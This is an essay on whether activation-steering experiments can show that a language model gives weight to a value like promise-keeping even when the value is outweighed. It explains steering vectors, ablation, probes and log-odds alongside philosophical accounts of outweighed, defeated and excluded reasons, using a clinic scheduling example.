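# Can steering experiments show that a model holds a value that competing considerations outweigh?

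## The question, and how steering works

Activation steering changes what a language model does without retraining it or rewording its instructions. While the model runs, a researcher adds a fixed list of numbers to its internal state, which makes the model write more warmly, for example, or makes it more likely to refuse. Most work on steering aims to control models, but the technique may also help explain a choice that a model has already made. In particular, it might show that a model gives weight to something, such as a promise, even when the model acts against it.

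Suppose a clinic uses a language model to schedule appointments. The model promises a patient the last appointment of the day. The clinic then asks her to confirm, but she does not answer. Another patient with an urgent need asks for the appointment, and the model gives that patient the slot.

Very different models could produce that output. The promise may have counted in favour of keeping the slot, but the urgent patient's need counted for more. Philosophers then call the promise outweighed. Alternatively, the missing confirmation may have cancelled the promise, leaving no reason to favour the first patient. The promise is then defeated. Or promises may play no part in any of this model's choices.

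The models can behave differently when circumstances change. Suppose the next caller has no urgent problem and would merely prefer a later time. A model that weighs the promise will probably hold the slot, because a promise outweighs a mild preference. A model that treats the unanswered request as cancelling the promise doesn't have that reason to hold it. Now suppose the first patient did confirm, and the urgent patient calls anyway. The model that weighs promises still gives the slot away, but the model for which silence cancelled the promise may now keep it, because the promise is still in force. The model that ignores promises behaves the same way in every case. A clinic that dislikes the outcome also needs to know what to fix, because changing the rule about confirmations has no effect on a model that gives promises no weight.

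The clinic should run these variants and observe the results. But each variant is a new text, which changes more than one thing inside the model. A request without urgency differs from an urgent one in tone and vocabulary as well as in what is at stake. Steering is attractive as a test because it changes the model's internal state directly, without changing the text.

### Why asking the model does not settle it

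The easiest test is to ask the assistant why it gave the slot away. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) measured how accurate such answers are when a model chooses between two options that differ in several respects. They trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on the choices of 100 imaginary agents. Each agent weighed five features of an item, such as a flat or a refrigerator, using random weights that never appeared in the training text. The researchers estimated the weights each model had learned from its later choices, and separately asked the model to report them. Reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For preferences that this training had not targeted, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.40, and they rose to about 0.70 after the models were trained to report accurately.

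A correlation of 0.46 is informative, and people reach about 0.80 at best. But it leaves almost four fifths of the variation in the weights unexplained, so it is too weak to support a conclusion about one promise in one decision. The design also does not address the clinic's question. The researchers modelled every choice as a weighted sum in which each feature always counts, so they could not test whether a model can report that something has stopped counting.

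It might be better to ask a model what would have changed its decision. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten open models classify a text, edit it as little as possible to flip their own classification, and then classify the edited version. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in model size. When the prompt made a model name the key evidence first, its edits matched human judgements of the evidence better but flipped its own answer less reliably. The tasks involved film reviews and logical relations between sentences, which are very different from promises, but the result is a reason not to trust an explanation just because it sounds sensible. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also points out that asking for an explanation may alter the decision process itself.

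Steering can also change what a model says about itself without changing what it does. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open models while the models either filled in personality questionnaires or played gambling games. Steering vectors built from descriptions of risk-loving people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed the gambling in none of 40. Vectors built from the models' own gambling choices changed the gambling in all 16 combinations and barely changed the questionnaire answers. Adding one vector of each kind, with opposite signs, usually made a model report more appetite for risk while taking less, or the reverse. If the same is true of promises, an assistant's statement that it takes promises seriously could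 have little to do with how it allocates appointments.

Researchers also dispute whether models can observe their own internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, argued that conversation alone cannot separate introspection from plausible invention, and so injected known concepts into models' activations and asked whether they noticed. Sometimes they did, though Lindsey calls the capacity highly unreliable. Kulveit (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a Qwen model denied such an injection in its text even though its activations showed clear signs of detecting it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that the models they tested could not reliably tell tampering with their internal state from odd input. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reran the injection experiments on a wide range of models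 in December and judged that other factors could account for much of the apparent success. A model's account of its own reasons is therefore a hypothesis to check against other evidence.

### Activations and steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers that passes through a series of layers. Each layer reads the list and adds to the numbers in it. The list at one layer and one position in the text is called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model common in steering experiments, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. People can't interpret these numbers directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a second model trained to translate them into sentences.

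Steering rests on the assumption that a concept corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in the space of such lists. To look for a "promise" direction, one can begin with two prompts that differ in little else:

- "The assistant promised Mrs Novak the 4.30 appointment. Another patient asks for it."
- "The assistant showed Mrs Novak the 4.30 appointment. Another patient asks for it."

The researcher runs the model on each prompt, records the activation at the last token in some chosen layer, and subtracts the second list from the first. What remains reflects the promise, but also the verb "promised" and anything else that happens to differ between these two sentences. So the researcher writes many more pairs, about lending a book or delivering a parcel, and averages the differences. Whatever is peculiar to one pair tends to wash out, and whatever the pairs share stays:

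v = (1/N) Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

Here h(xᵢ⁺) is the activation on the i-th prompt with a promise, h(xᵢ⁻) is the activation on the paired prompt without one, and N is the number of pairs. The steering vector v is the average activation with a promise minus the average without one, so the method is called "difference of means". *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes it as the most widely used method.

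The choice of pairs affects what the vector represents. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) pairs two responses to the same prompt, one that exhibits the wanted behaviour and one that does not. For the clinic, this would mean contrasting replies that keep a promise with replies that break one. The resulting vector would represent promise-keeping and may differ from a vector for the presence of a promise.

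To steer, the researcher runs the model on the clinic's prompt and, at the chosen layer, replaces the activation h with

h + αv

and lets the remaining layers carry on from there. The number α sets the dose. A positive dose pushes the activation towards what the prompts with promises had in common, a negative dose pushes it the other way, and a dose of zero leaves the model as it was. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, use exactly these two formulas, though they doubt that a vector always controls what its name suggests.

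Doses from different papers are hard to compare because the vectors differ in length. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore scaled their doses so that a dose of 1 moves the activation by one standard deviation of its natural spread along each direction. They injected every vector at both +α and −α and took the difference between the two results. Almost any disturbance of this size changes the output somewhat, so they did the same with random directions and counted an effect only when it was clearly larger than the random ones. Very large doses are not much use because the text starts to deteriorate.

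### Ablation, patching and probes

Ablation removes from an activation whatever lies along a given direction. If u is the steering vector rescaled to length one, the amount of the activation along it is the dot product h·u, and ablation replaces h with

h − (h·u)u

Ablation sets an activation's component along a direction to zero, whereas a negative dose subtracts a fixed amount. Suppose one prompt produces an activation with 4 units along the promise direction and another produces one with 0.5. Subtracting 3 units leaves 1 and −2.5, and ordinary text may never produce a value like −2.5. Ablation leaves both at zero. Zero doesn't necessarily mean "no promise", since prompts without a promise may have some other value. Later layers can also add the information back, which is why Kocielnik and colleagues ablated at every layer and every token.

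Patching replaces an activation with the one the model had on another input. For example, one could run the assistant on a version of the case in which the patient confirmed, save the activation at a particular layer and token, and paste it into the run in which she did not. If the assistant now keeps the slot, that activation carried information about the confirmation that affects the choice. Patching doesn't use an averaged direction, so it avoids the assumption that a concept is a direction. However, it also copies everything else in the saved activation.

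A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations without changing them. It typically computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and compares it with a threshold. A researcher trains it on labelled examples to distinguish, say, prompts that contain a promise from prompts that don't. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. A probe might well detect a promise even in an assistant that gives promises no weight, because the model has to represent the sentence to understand it.

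### Log-odds

The assistant's decision comes down to two answers, keep the slot or give it away, and the natural measure of a two-way choice is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities:

log-odds = ln [P(keep) / P(give away)]

Zero means the model is equally likely to keep the slot or give it away. If these are the only two answers, a value of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of keeping it, 2 to 88%, 3 to 95% and 4 to 98%. Negative values correspond to the same chances of giving it away, so −1 is a 73% chance of doing so.

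The same push changes a probability much less when it is near 0 or 100% than when it is near 50%. Adding one unit of log-odds raises a probability from 50% to 73%, but from 95% only to 98%. Measuring both shifts in log-odds makes them comparable. Log-odds also relate directly to how the model computes its answer. It gives every possible next token a score, and the log-odds between two single-token answers are exactly the difference between their scores. For longer answers, Gao and colleagues average each answer's log-probability over its tokens and then subtract one average from the other.

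Log-odds are useful for the clinic's question mainly because they can show an effect of steering that doesn't change the decision. If steering lowers an assistant's chance of giving the slot away from 98% to 88%, nearly every patient would get the same reply as before, but the log-odds would fall by about two units.

### Where steering came from

Arithmetic on models' internal states predates today's chatbots. In 2013, researchers working on word embeddings showed that adding and subtracting word vectors could solve some analogies, and image-generation researchers later found directions that made faces smile. Early methods for steering language models needed either a separate trained classifier (2020) or a new optimisation for every vector (2022).

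Turner and colleagues made steering much simpler in 2023 with Activation Addition, which needs only two prompts. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025), the revised version of their paper, gives the example of subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". Adding the resulting vector led a model to continue "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. A "wedding" vector made GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, talk about weddings more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% without it. The gains on practical tasks were smaller. On a standard set of prompts that tend to provoke abuse, steering reduced measured toxicity by about a fifth but made the text less fluent.

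Contrastive Activation Addition (Rimsky et al., 2024) averages over many pairs. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) reports that this made the vectors more robust. But Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reviewed evidence that a vector that works on average can have no effect in some cases and the opposite of the intended effect in others. Braun's own tests suggested that steering works better when the differences within the training pairs all point in roughly the same direction.

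By 2026 steering was being used well beyond research demonstrations. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic listed steering vectors among the hidden safeguards meant to stop its model Claude Fable 5 from helping with frontier AI development, and that after protests it dropped the concealment within 48 hours. In November *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) showed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had in effect used activation steering when it improved a small model's mathematics by editing its weights. The same month *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reported that the output of single neurons can steer about as well as trained vectors, without any labelled pairs. The use closest to the clinic's problem is auditing. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering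 Vectors* uses steering to test how sensitive a model's decisions are to concepts such as gender.

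## Ways a consideration can fail to decide a choice

A promise can matter and still not settle who gets an appointment. In the clinic's case, the urgent patient's need might outweigh the promise, or the first patient's silence might cancel it. Philosophers have described several other ways this can happen, usually with people in mind and often with promises as their examples, so for now I will replace the assistant with a human receptionist. She has promised Mrs Novak the 4.30 appointment, and somebody else now wants it.

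### Prima facie duties and pro tanto reasons

The modern discussion goes back to Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930). Ross imagines that he has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. He thinks he should break it, and he wants a theory that permits this without making promises unimportant. Kant's theory never permits breaking a promise to relieve distress. G. E. Moore's theory permits breaking promises too easily. If the only duty is to produce the most good, then someone should break a promise that would bring one person 1,000 units of good whenever another act would bring somebody else 1,001, and Ross doubts that anyone really believes this.

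Ross's own answer is that he has two prima facie duties, one to keep his promise and one to relieve distress. An act is a prima facie duty if it has some feature, such as fulfilling a promise, that would make it a person's actual duty if the act had no other morally significant features. Ross apologises for the name because "prima facie" suggests a first impression that may turn out to be wrong, and he means something real. He compares a prima facie duty to a force such as gravity. Each force on a body gives it a tendency to move in some direction, and its actual movement depends on all the forces together.

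Philosophers now usually talk about pro tanto reasons, from the Latin for "to that extent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a joke. The fact that it is funny is a pro tanto reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a pro tanto reason not to. Both reasons count, even the one that is outweighed. Ross's prima facie duties fit this vocabulary fairly well. According to the encyclopedia's *William David Ross*, Ross himself wrote that a promise constitutes a reason to fulfil it, although scholars dispute whether prima facie duties are simply reasons.

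### Outweighed, disabled and undercut

An outweighed reason keeps its full weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* assigns illustrative weights to a case like Ross's. You have promised to meet a friend at a café, and on the way you see a child in a burning building. Saving the child has a weight of 100 and the promise a weight of 25. You ought to save the child, but the promise still weighs 25, as it would if there were no fire. If the receptionist rightly gives Mrs Novak's slot to a patient in severe pain, the promise was probably outweighed in the same way.

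The philosopher Jonathan Dancy pointed to promises made under duress. Suppose a man threatens the receptionist until she promises him the 4.30 slot. A promise is normally a reason to do what was promised, but this one arguably gives her no reason to let him have the slot. Dancy calls the coercion a disabler, meaning a fact that stops something from being a reason when it otherwise would be one. Chwang, who writes on coerced promises, adds that in a clear example the threat must be over once the man has his promise. If he can still hurt her, he is simply extorting the appointment, and her promise makes no difference.

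The coercion does not favour any other patient. If nobody else wants the slot, the receptionist still has no reason to hold it for the man who threatened her, though she would hold it for Mrs Novak. Cullity's handbook chapter *Weighing Reasons*, which has the same title as the encyclopedia entry, gives a subtler case. A soldier has orders to take a tradesman's van, and the soldier's brother, who is in the same trade, would profit from it. On one view, which Cullity says still needs an argument, the brother's profit is no reason for the soldier to take the van, because he is acting for the army and not for himself. His military role is no reason against taking the van, since the army ordered him to take it. On this view, the role only explains why his brother's profit does not count.

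Evidence can fail in a parallel way. John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater for a belief, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives an example of each. In the first, Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field, and then the owner tells her there are no sheep there. His statement is a rebutting defeater, a reason to believe the opposite. In the second, a visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red, and the superintendent explains that red lamps are shining on them. This explanation is an undercutting defeater, because it means the widgets' red appearance is no longer evidence that they are red, though they may well be.

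Both kinds can arise at the clinic's front desk. Say the receptionist finds a note in the diary that she promised Mrs Novak the slot. A colleague who heard the call might tell her that she promised nothing, which rebuts the note. Or he might tell her that the diary software adds such notes to every booking, which undercuts it. In both cases she has reason to doubt that she made a promise, whereas in the case of the coerced promise she knows that she made one.

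Pollock uses "defeat" for both rebutting and undercutting, and many writers also call an outweighed reason defeated. For the clinic's problem, it is better to call a reason defeated only when it has stopped counting. Strength may also work differently in outweighing and undercutting. A weaker reason cannot outweigh a stronger one, but Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, report that the two leading formal theories disagree about whether it can undercut one. Suppose Eric says that Tweety is a bird, and Rachael, who is less reliable than Eric, says that Eric is unreliable. Pollock requires an undercutter to be at least as strong as the reason it undercuts, so Rachael's statement does not undercut Eric's. Horty drops that requirement. His view seems plausible because Rachael is not talking about birds at all, though it is odd that a less reliable witness could discredit a more reliable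 one.

### Attenuated, reversed, excluded and silenced

Some facts only make a reason count for less, and philosophers then call the reason attenuated. A fact that makes a reason count for more is an amplifier. Both kinds of fact are modifiers, which change how much a reason counts, whereas conditions such as disablers determine whether it counts at all. If Mrs Novak mentions that she could just as easily come tomorrow, the receptionist's promise still counts, but a smaller competing need will be enough to outweigh it.

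The line between weakening a reason and cancelling it is less clear than it sounds. Schroeder (2008), in *Holism, Weight, and Undercutting*, suggests that complete undercutting is just the limit of weakening, and that people say "no reason" when a reason has become too weak to mention. He discusses a well-known case in which you see Tom Grabit leave a library, pull a book from under his shirt and run off, which is a good reason to think that Tom stole a book. Many philosophers say that if Tom has an identical twin, what you saw is no reason at all to blame him. But blaming Tom would be an even worse mistake if he were one of three identical siblings, so what you saw must still have counted for something when there were only two. If Schroeder is right, someone's sincere statement that a promise no longer counts is poor evidence that its weight is exactly zero.

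Reversal changes the direction of a reason. That someone would enjoy something normally counts in favour of helping them do it. If what they enjoy is humiliating people, Dancy thinks their enjoyment counts against helping. Or suppose a patient bribed the receptionist and she promised him the slot in return. Perhaps her promise is now a reason to give the slot to somebody else, because keeping it would complete the corrupt bargain. But it could also be that the bribe voids the promise and is itself the reason against giving him the slot, in which case no reason has changed direction. Even some philosophers who accept disablers, including Cullity, reject Dancy's humiliation example.

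Joseph Raz introduced a different idea, the exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on some other reason. In his example, Colin has promised his wife that he will consider only their son's interests in decisions about the boy's schooling. The expense of a private school remains a reason against it, but Colin may not act on that reason. The exclusion leaves the balance of reasons unchanged. At the clinic, a manager with the authority to do so might tell the receptionist to allocate late appointments on medical grounds alone. She would then have to ignore the promise, even though it kept its full weight.

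Philosophers dispute whether that description is right. In Raz's version of the soldier and the van, the inconvenience to the tradesman far outweighs the van's military use, but the order excludes the inconvenience as a reason. Raz thinks this explains why the soldier can be glad if he tries to obey and something prevents him. Cullity replies that ordinary weighing explains it too, because the order is a strong enough reason to outweigh the inconvenience, and the soldier can be glad for the tradesman while admitting that he did not do what he ought. Nair and Horty set out a third reading, on which an exclusionary reason is simply an undercutting defeater for actions, so the excluded reason does drop out of the balance.

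John McDowell's notion of silencing comes from Aristotle's picture of virtue. A virtuous person who sees that eating a third doughnut would be gluttonous isn't tempted by it. McDowell infers that the pleasure of eating it gives her no reason to eat it in this case, because a genuine reason would tempt her. The pleasure is silenced by the requirement to refrain, or by the considerations that create that requirement. By analogy, a virtuous receptionist who sees that she must help the patient in pain would find that her promise to Mrs Novak no longer gave her any reason to keep the slot.

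The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on weighing reasons describes this as odd when the reasons are close. Suppose the promise weighs 49 and the other patient's need weighs 50. The need outweighs the promise by one unit, so the receptionist must give the slot away. But if that requirement silences the promise, the promise now weighs nothing and the need outweighs it by 50. Yet the promise apparently had to weigh 49 to begin with, or the need would have had nothing to outweigh. Defenders of silencing can limit it to a narrow range of cases, but they then concede that most conflicts are settled by weighing.

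| How the promise fails | Does it still count for keeping the slot? | What prevents it from deciding | Would a weightier promise have won? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outweighed | Yes, in full | Stronger reasons on the other side | Yes |
| Disabled (for evidence, undercut) | No | A fact that need not favour the other side | No |
| Attenuated | Yes, but less | A fact that reduces its weight, so that a rival can win | Yes |
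| Reversed | No, it counts against | A fact that changes its direction | No, it would count against more strongly |
| Excluded | Yes, in full, according to Raz | A reason not to act on it | No |
| Silenced | No | The requirement that the winning side creates | Yes, if that prevented the requirement |

### Holism and atomism

Disablers and reversals exist only if the same fact can be a reason in one situation and not in another. Holists about reasons think that it can, and atomists deny it. The encyclopedia's definition of atomism is that a reason has the same weight in every context, so a single case of attenuation would refute it. But Dancy's definition, which Donnan (2008) reproduces in *Philosophical Society's Members' Day 2008*, is compatible with attenuation because it requires only that a reason remain a reason and keep its direction.

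Holism has gained ground since the 1990s, partly because it explains why relationships matter. Most people think you may save your own child rather than two strangers' children, and a holist can say that being the child's parent amplifies your reason to save her. Ross, however, is usually read as an atomist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, he accepted general principles about prima facie duties but none about what a person ought to do overall.

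Atomists' standard reply to alleged cases of defeat is that the holist has misdescribed the reason. A coerced promise was never a reason, they say, because the real reason is that one promised freely. Ross had to give this kind of reply repeatedly to W. A. Pickard-Cambridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Ross recounts their exchange. In one case, Chuck promises to put a new string on Peter's violin by four o'clock the next day, but Peter then falls ill and can never play again. Ross answered that both men understood the promise to be void in that event. In another, a miser poses as a pauper and gets Richard to promise him $100. Ross answered that the miser had broken an implied agreement to tell the truth. In a third, Anne promises $100 to a poor man, who then wins the lottery. Ross answered that she had promised to pay a poor man, and the man was no longer poor.

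These replies work, but Ross seems to have chosen each interpretation to get the right verdict. They are still attractive because a few reasons with constant effects would explain many complicated cases, just as a few forces explain complicated movements. Cullity also shows that some apparent holism is superficial. The fact that a man's wife has gone into labour is a reason to take her to hospital, but not if the hospital is unsafe. The deeper reason, that she should give birth somewhere safe, is the same in both cases. In *Ethics without reasons?*, Crisp (2007) makes the same complaint about Dancy's examples, since he thinks none of them involves an ultimate reason. He finds it hard to believe that causing suffering to an animal could ever fail to count against an action.

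Hooker (2013), in *Introduction*, summarises Dancy's answer, which is that the conditions a reason depends on are not part of the reason. This seems right about the freely made promise. The receptionist holds the slot because she promised it to Mrs Novak, and the fact that nobody threatened her is not a further reason to hold it. Schroeder and Cullity offer compromises. Schroeder thinks that a fact may always remain a reason while its weight depends on everything else. Cullity, in the earlier paper *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, argues that some considerations always count in the same direction and others don't.

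This dispute makes only a limited difference to the clinic case. If Mrs Novak never confirmed, a holist says that her silence disabled the promise, while an atomist says that she never had a confirmed promise, which is the only kind that counts as a reason. Both expect the receptionist to hold the slot for a patient who did confirm, so neither thinks that promises are absent from the receptionist's choices. The dispute does affect what an investigator should look for, because "a promise" and "a promise still in force" are different considerations, and only the second is missing in Mrs Novak's case.

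### Telling an outweighed reason from a defeated one

If the receptionist gives the slot away, the promise may have been outweighed or defeated. Philosophers rely mainly on three signs to tell which, and each can mislead.

The clinic variant with a less urgent caller relied on the first sign, that an outweighed reason should return when its rival weakens but a defeated one should not. This is probably the most useful of the three signs, but it fails when the rival is also the defeater. Suppose the clinic tells every patient that a booking lapses if an urgent case comes in. The urgent patient's need is then a reason to give her the slot, and it also cancels the promise to Mrs Novak. If the need is removed, the promise returns, just as it would if it had been outweighed. McDowell's silenced reasons also return once the opposing requirement is gone.

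It also helps to change the promise while leaving the rival consideration alone. Suppose Mrs Novak has arranged a long journey around the appointment, giving the promise more weight. If the promise was outweighed, enough extra weight should save the slot for her. Under the clinic's rule, nothing that would normally add weight to the promise makes a difference, because the booking has lapsed. This test doesn't help with silencing, because a weightier promise could prevent the requirement from arising.

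Investigators should also weaken the competing consideration rather than replace it with a different one, because a reason may be weighty against one alternative and irrelevant against another. In a case from Frances Kamm, you can stand by while a child burns, save the child and suffer severe burns, or keep a promise to meet a friend. Avoiding the burns is a weighty reason to stand by rather than save the child, but it is no reason to stand by rather than meet the friend, because you escape the burns either way. So if a consideration starts to affect the choice when the alternatives change, it may have been irrelevant before rather than outweighed.

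Defeated reasons can return too, when something removes the defeater. In Nair and Horty's example, if Susan reports that Rachael is unreliable, Rachael's warning about Eric loses its force and Eric's word counts again. If the receptionist finds Mrs Novak's confirmation in the spam folder, the promise is back in force. So a reason's return is informative only if we know what brought it back.

A second sign is that a reason that loses to strong rivals can still decide between evenly matched options. Ross says that if he could do equal good by keeping a promise or by helping someone to whom he had promised nothing, he would not hesitate to keep the promise. A disabled promise should make no difference to that choice. But a genuine reason does not always break a deadlock. Cullity imagines choosing between two restaurants and a Chopin concert. Angela's is better than Bernie's, but the concert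 may be neither better nor worse than either restaurant, nor exactly as good. The real reason to prefer Angela's to Bernie's therefore doesn't settle the choice between dinner and the concert. According to Raz, an excluded reason keeps all its weight, but it doesn't break ties either if the agent respects the exclusion.

It is also possible to make the opposite error and treat something as a reason because it broke a tie. Nair and Horty describe someone who has accidentally promised a private dinner on the same evening to each of two identical twins, in identical circumstances. He has to choose, so he might pick the twin whose name comes first in the alphabet, even though alphabetical order is no reason to prefer either twin. A receptionist with two equally needy callers might likewise pick the one with a lapsed promise just to have a way of choosing. An arbitrary rule of this kind should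 give way as soon as either caller has a slightly better claim, but a real but very weak reason would too, so this test can't distinguish them.

Regret and apology are the third sign that a reason has survived being outweighed. When we rightly break a promise to relieve someone's distress, Ross says, we feel compunction, though not shame or repentance, and we recognise a duty to make it up to the person we let down. In the 1960s, Bernard Williams argued that a moral demand doesn't simply disappear when we rightly decline to meet it, as a belief does when we find it to be false, and that regret is often the proper response to what we left undone. On this view, a receptionist who owes Mrs Novak an apology and an early slot tomorrow had a reason that survived.

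However, many outweighed reasons leave nothing behind. Someone who keeps a funny joke to himself to spare another guest embarrassment owes nobody compensation for the joke. And people often feel regret where no reason was outweighed. Williams later described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver will feel terrible in a way that a bystander won't, but he never chose to sacrifice one reason to another. Something can also remain after a promise has lapsed. Ross suggested that even after Anne's poor man won the lottery, she might still consider paying him if she had a very delicate sense of honour, because she had been careless to promise without conditions. If Mrs Novak turns up at 4.30 after failing to confirm, the receptionist will probably apologise, and we can infer little from her apology about whether the promise still counted when she gave the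 slot away.

### What counts and what an agent treats as counting

Most of these theories are about what really matters, and only indirectly about anyone's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on weighing reasons is explicitly about how morality, for example, turns reasons into verdicts, not how a person should deliberate. The clinic's question is about psychology, namely what the receptionist, or the assistant, treated as a reason.

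The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reasons for action separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. A consideration can be either kind without being the other. For example, a corrupt finance minister might introduce a sugar tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which motivates her but does not favour the tax. Cullity adds that a mistake about one's reasons need not be irrational. If a man's pregnant wife convincingly pretends to be in labour, he acts rationally when he drives her to hospital, even though there is no good reason for the trip.

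An agent can also mistakenly treat a good reason as defeated. Suppose the clinic's terms say that a booking stands unless the patient cancels it, but the receptionist misremembers them and thinks that an unconfirmed booking lapses. When the urgent patient calls, the receptionist gives her the slot without giving the promise any weight. The promise was in force, and she ought to have given the slot away because the urgent patient's need outweighed it, but she didn't decide on that basis. "Defeated" correctly describes her psychology, and her mistake will show when the next caller has only a mild preference and she gives away a slot she should have kept. In the reverse case, a receptionist might keep giving weight to a promise that has no force because somebody extorted it from her.

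This changes what "weight" refers to. Schroeder holds that the weight of a reason depends on how much weight correct deliberation would place on it, not on how seriously people actually take it. But for a psychological question, the weight of the promise is how much it moves this agent, correctly or not. The promise can have weight even if the agent doesn't think about it. Cullity observes that when someone collapses at a bus stop, stopping to list the reasons for and against helping would itself be irrational. A bystander who rushes over without thinking of the friend he promised to meet may still be someone who keeps his promises.

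## What it means for a model to hold a value it does not act on

Like that bystander, the clinic's assistant may value keeping promises even when it breaks one. It lacks the value only if promises never matter to it. Whether it holds the value is a separate question from whether the value bore on its decision about Mrs Novak's appointment. If the assistant treated her silence as cancelling the promise, it gave the promise no weight in that decision, but it still holds the value because it would have kept the slot for a patient who confirmed. If the urgent patient's need outweighed the promise, the assistant holds the value and gave it weight in the decision.

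Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the distinction between dispositional and occurrent attitudes. Someone's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional, because she holds it even while asleep. A judgement that she is making right now is occurrent. Chalmers suggests that a neural network's weights (the numbers that training fixes) would encode dispositional attitudes and its activations would encode occurrent ones. The assistant's general regard for promises would then be in its weights, and any influence on Mrs Novak's case would appear in the activations of that run. Steering changes only activations, so a researcher has to infer what the weights encode from how the model responds to the change.

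### What holding a value consists in

Philosophers of mind disagree about what it takes to have a belief or a desire, and their accounts extend fairly easily to values. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, apply the main accounts to AI agents. On dispositional accounts, to have a desire is to be disposed to act in certain ways in various circumstances. In Robert Stalnaker's version, people desire something if they tend to act in ways that would achieve it if their beliefs were true. By that standard, the assistant values promise-keeping if, in a suitable range of cases, a promise makes it more likely to do what it believes will fulfil the promise, however it works inside. Some dispositionalists also require dispositions to have conscious experiences, and Eric Schwitzgebel would count a system that had only the other dispositions as a borderline case.

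It is hard to say which cases are suitable. Turyn's *On dispositional masks* reports an objection by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman to accounts that appeal to ideal conditions. Even a sheet of paper would break when dropped in conditions ideal for breaking it, but paper isn't fragile. Steering raises the same problem, because adding enough of the right vector could probably get almost any model to keep the slot. If steered runs count as suitable cases, nearly every model has nearly every value. It is better to say that the value consists in what the model does without steering, and to treat steering as evidence about that.

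Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has a desire if the best account of its behaviour as a whole includes that desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss an AI agent in a simulated town called Smallville. The agent's initial description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and it invited every resident and asked each one what activities to include. Without the goal, little connects these conversations. An investigator might likewise find that hundreds of the assistant's decisions make sense only if it gives promises some weight, and so attribute that value to the assistant. Mrs Novak's case could remain unclear, though, if the whole record fits "promises lapse without confirmation" as well as it fits "urgent needs outweigh promises".

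Davidson restricted the interpreter to behaviour, but Chalmers points out that David Lewis allowed the interpreter all the physical facts about a person. Chalmers proposes an equivalent for AI that starts from the computational facts, including weights and activations. An interpreter of this kind can also use the results of steering.

Representational accounts require an inner state that functions as the value. In Smallville such states are easy to find, because the program stores each agent's goals as sentences in a text file that the language model uses when it plans. If the clinic's assistant values promises, it probably learned to do so in training, and no file lists the value. A representationalist has to look for it in the model's activations, so steering is more directly useful on this account than on the others.

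But finding a concept in a model's activations isn't enough to show that the model holds a value. Chalmers notes that if the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The same proposition can also be believed, held as a goal or merely supposed. Activations that carry information about a promise might encode that Mrs Novak was promised the slot, that she expects to get it, or that the assistant should honour the promise, and only the last resembles a value.

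Beliefs are easier to check than values. Researchers who trained a network to play the board game Othello could train probes to read the positions of the tiles from its activations, because they knew where the tiles were. Nobody has a list of a model's true goals to train a probe on. Chalmers also discusses a feature that researchers found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet and labelled "sycophancy". It is active when the model flatters someone, but a model can flatter without a concept of flattery. Similarly, a "promise-keeping" direction could reflect what the assistant is about to do without representing anything the assistant treats as a reason.

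The assistant doesn't need a mind to hold a value in the sense used here. A thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. Chalmers counts such states as generalised attitudes, which help explain what a system does whether or not it is conscious. The clinic can use "value" in this modest sense.

### Which standards for belief carry over

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose that an inner state is belief-like to the extent that it meets standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They wrote these standards for beliefs, and some suit values better than others.

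Accuracy means that the state should mostly match the truth on questions where the model ought to know the answer. The reason given is that a model's true beliefs should help to explain its success. This standard doesn't carry over to values, since a researcher can't use a list of facts to check whether a value is correct. One could require that the state respond to whether someone has made a promise, but a mere belief about the promise would also meet that requirement.

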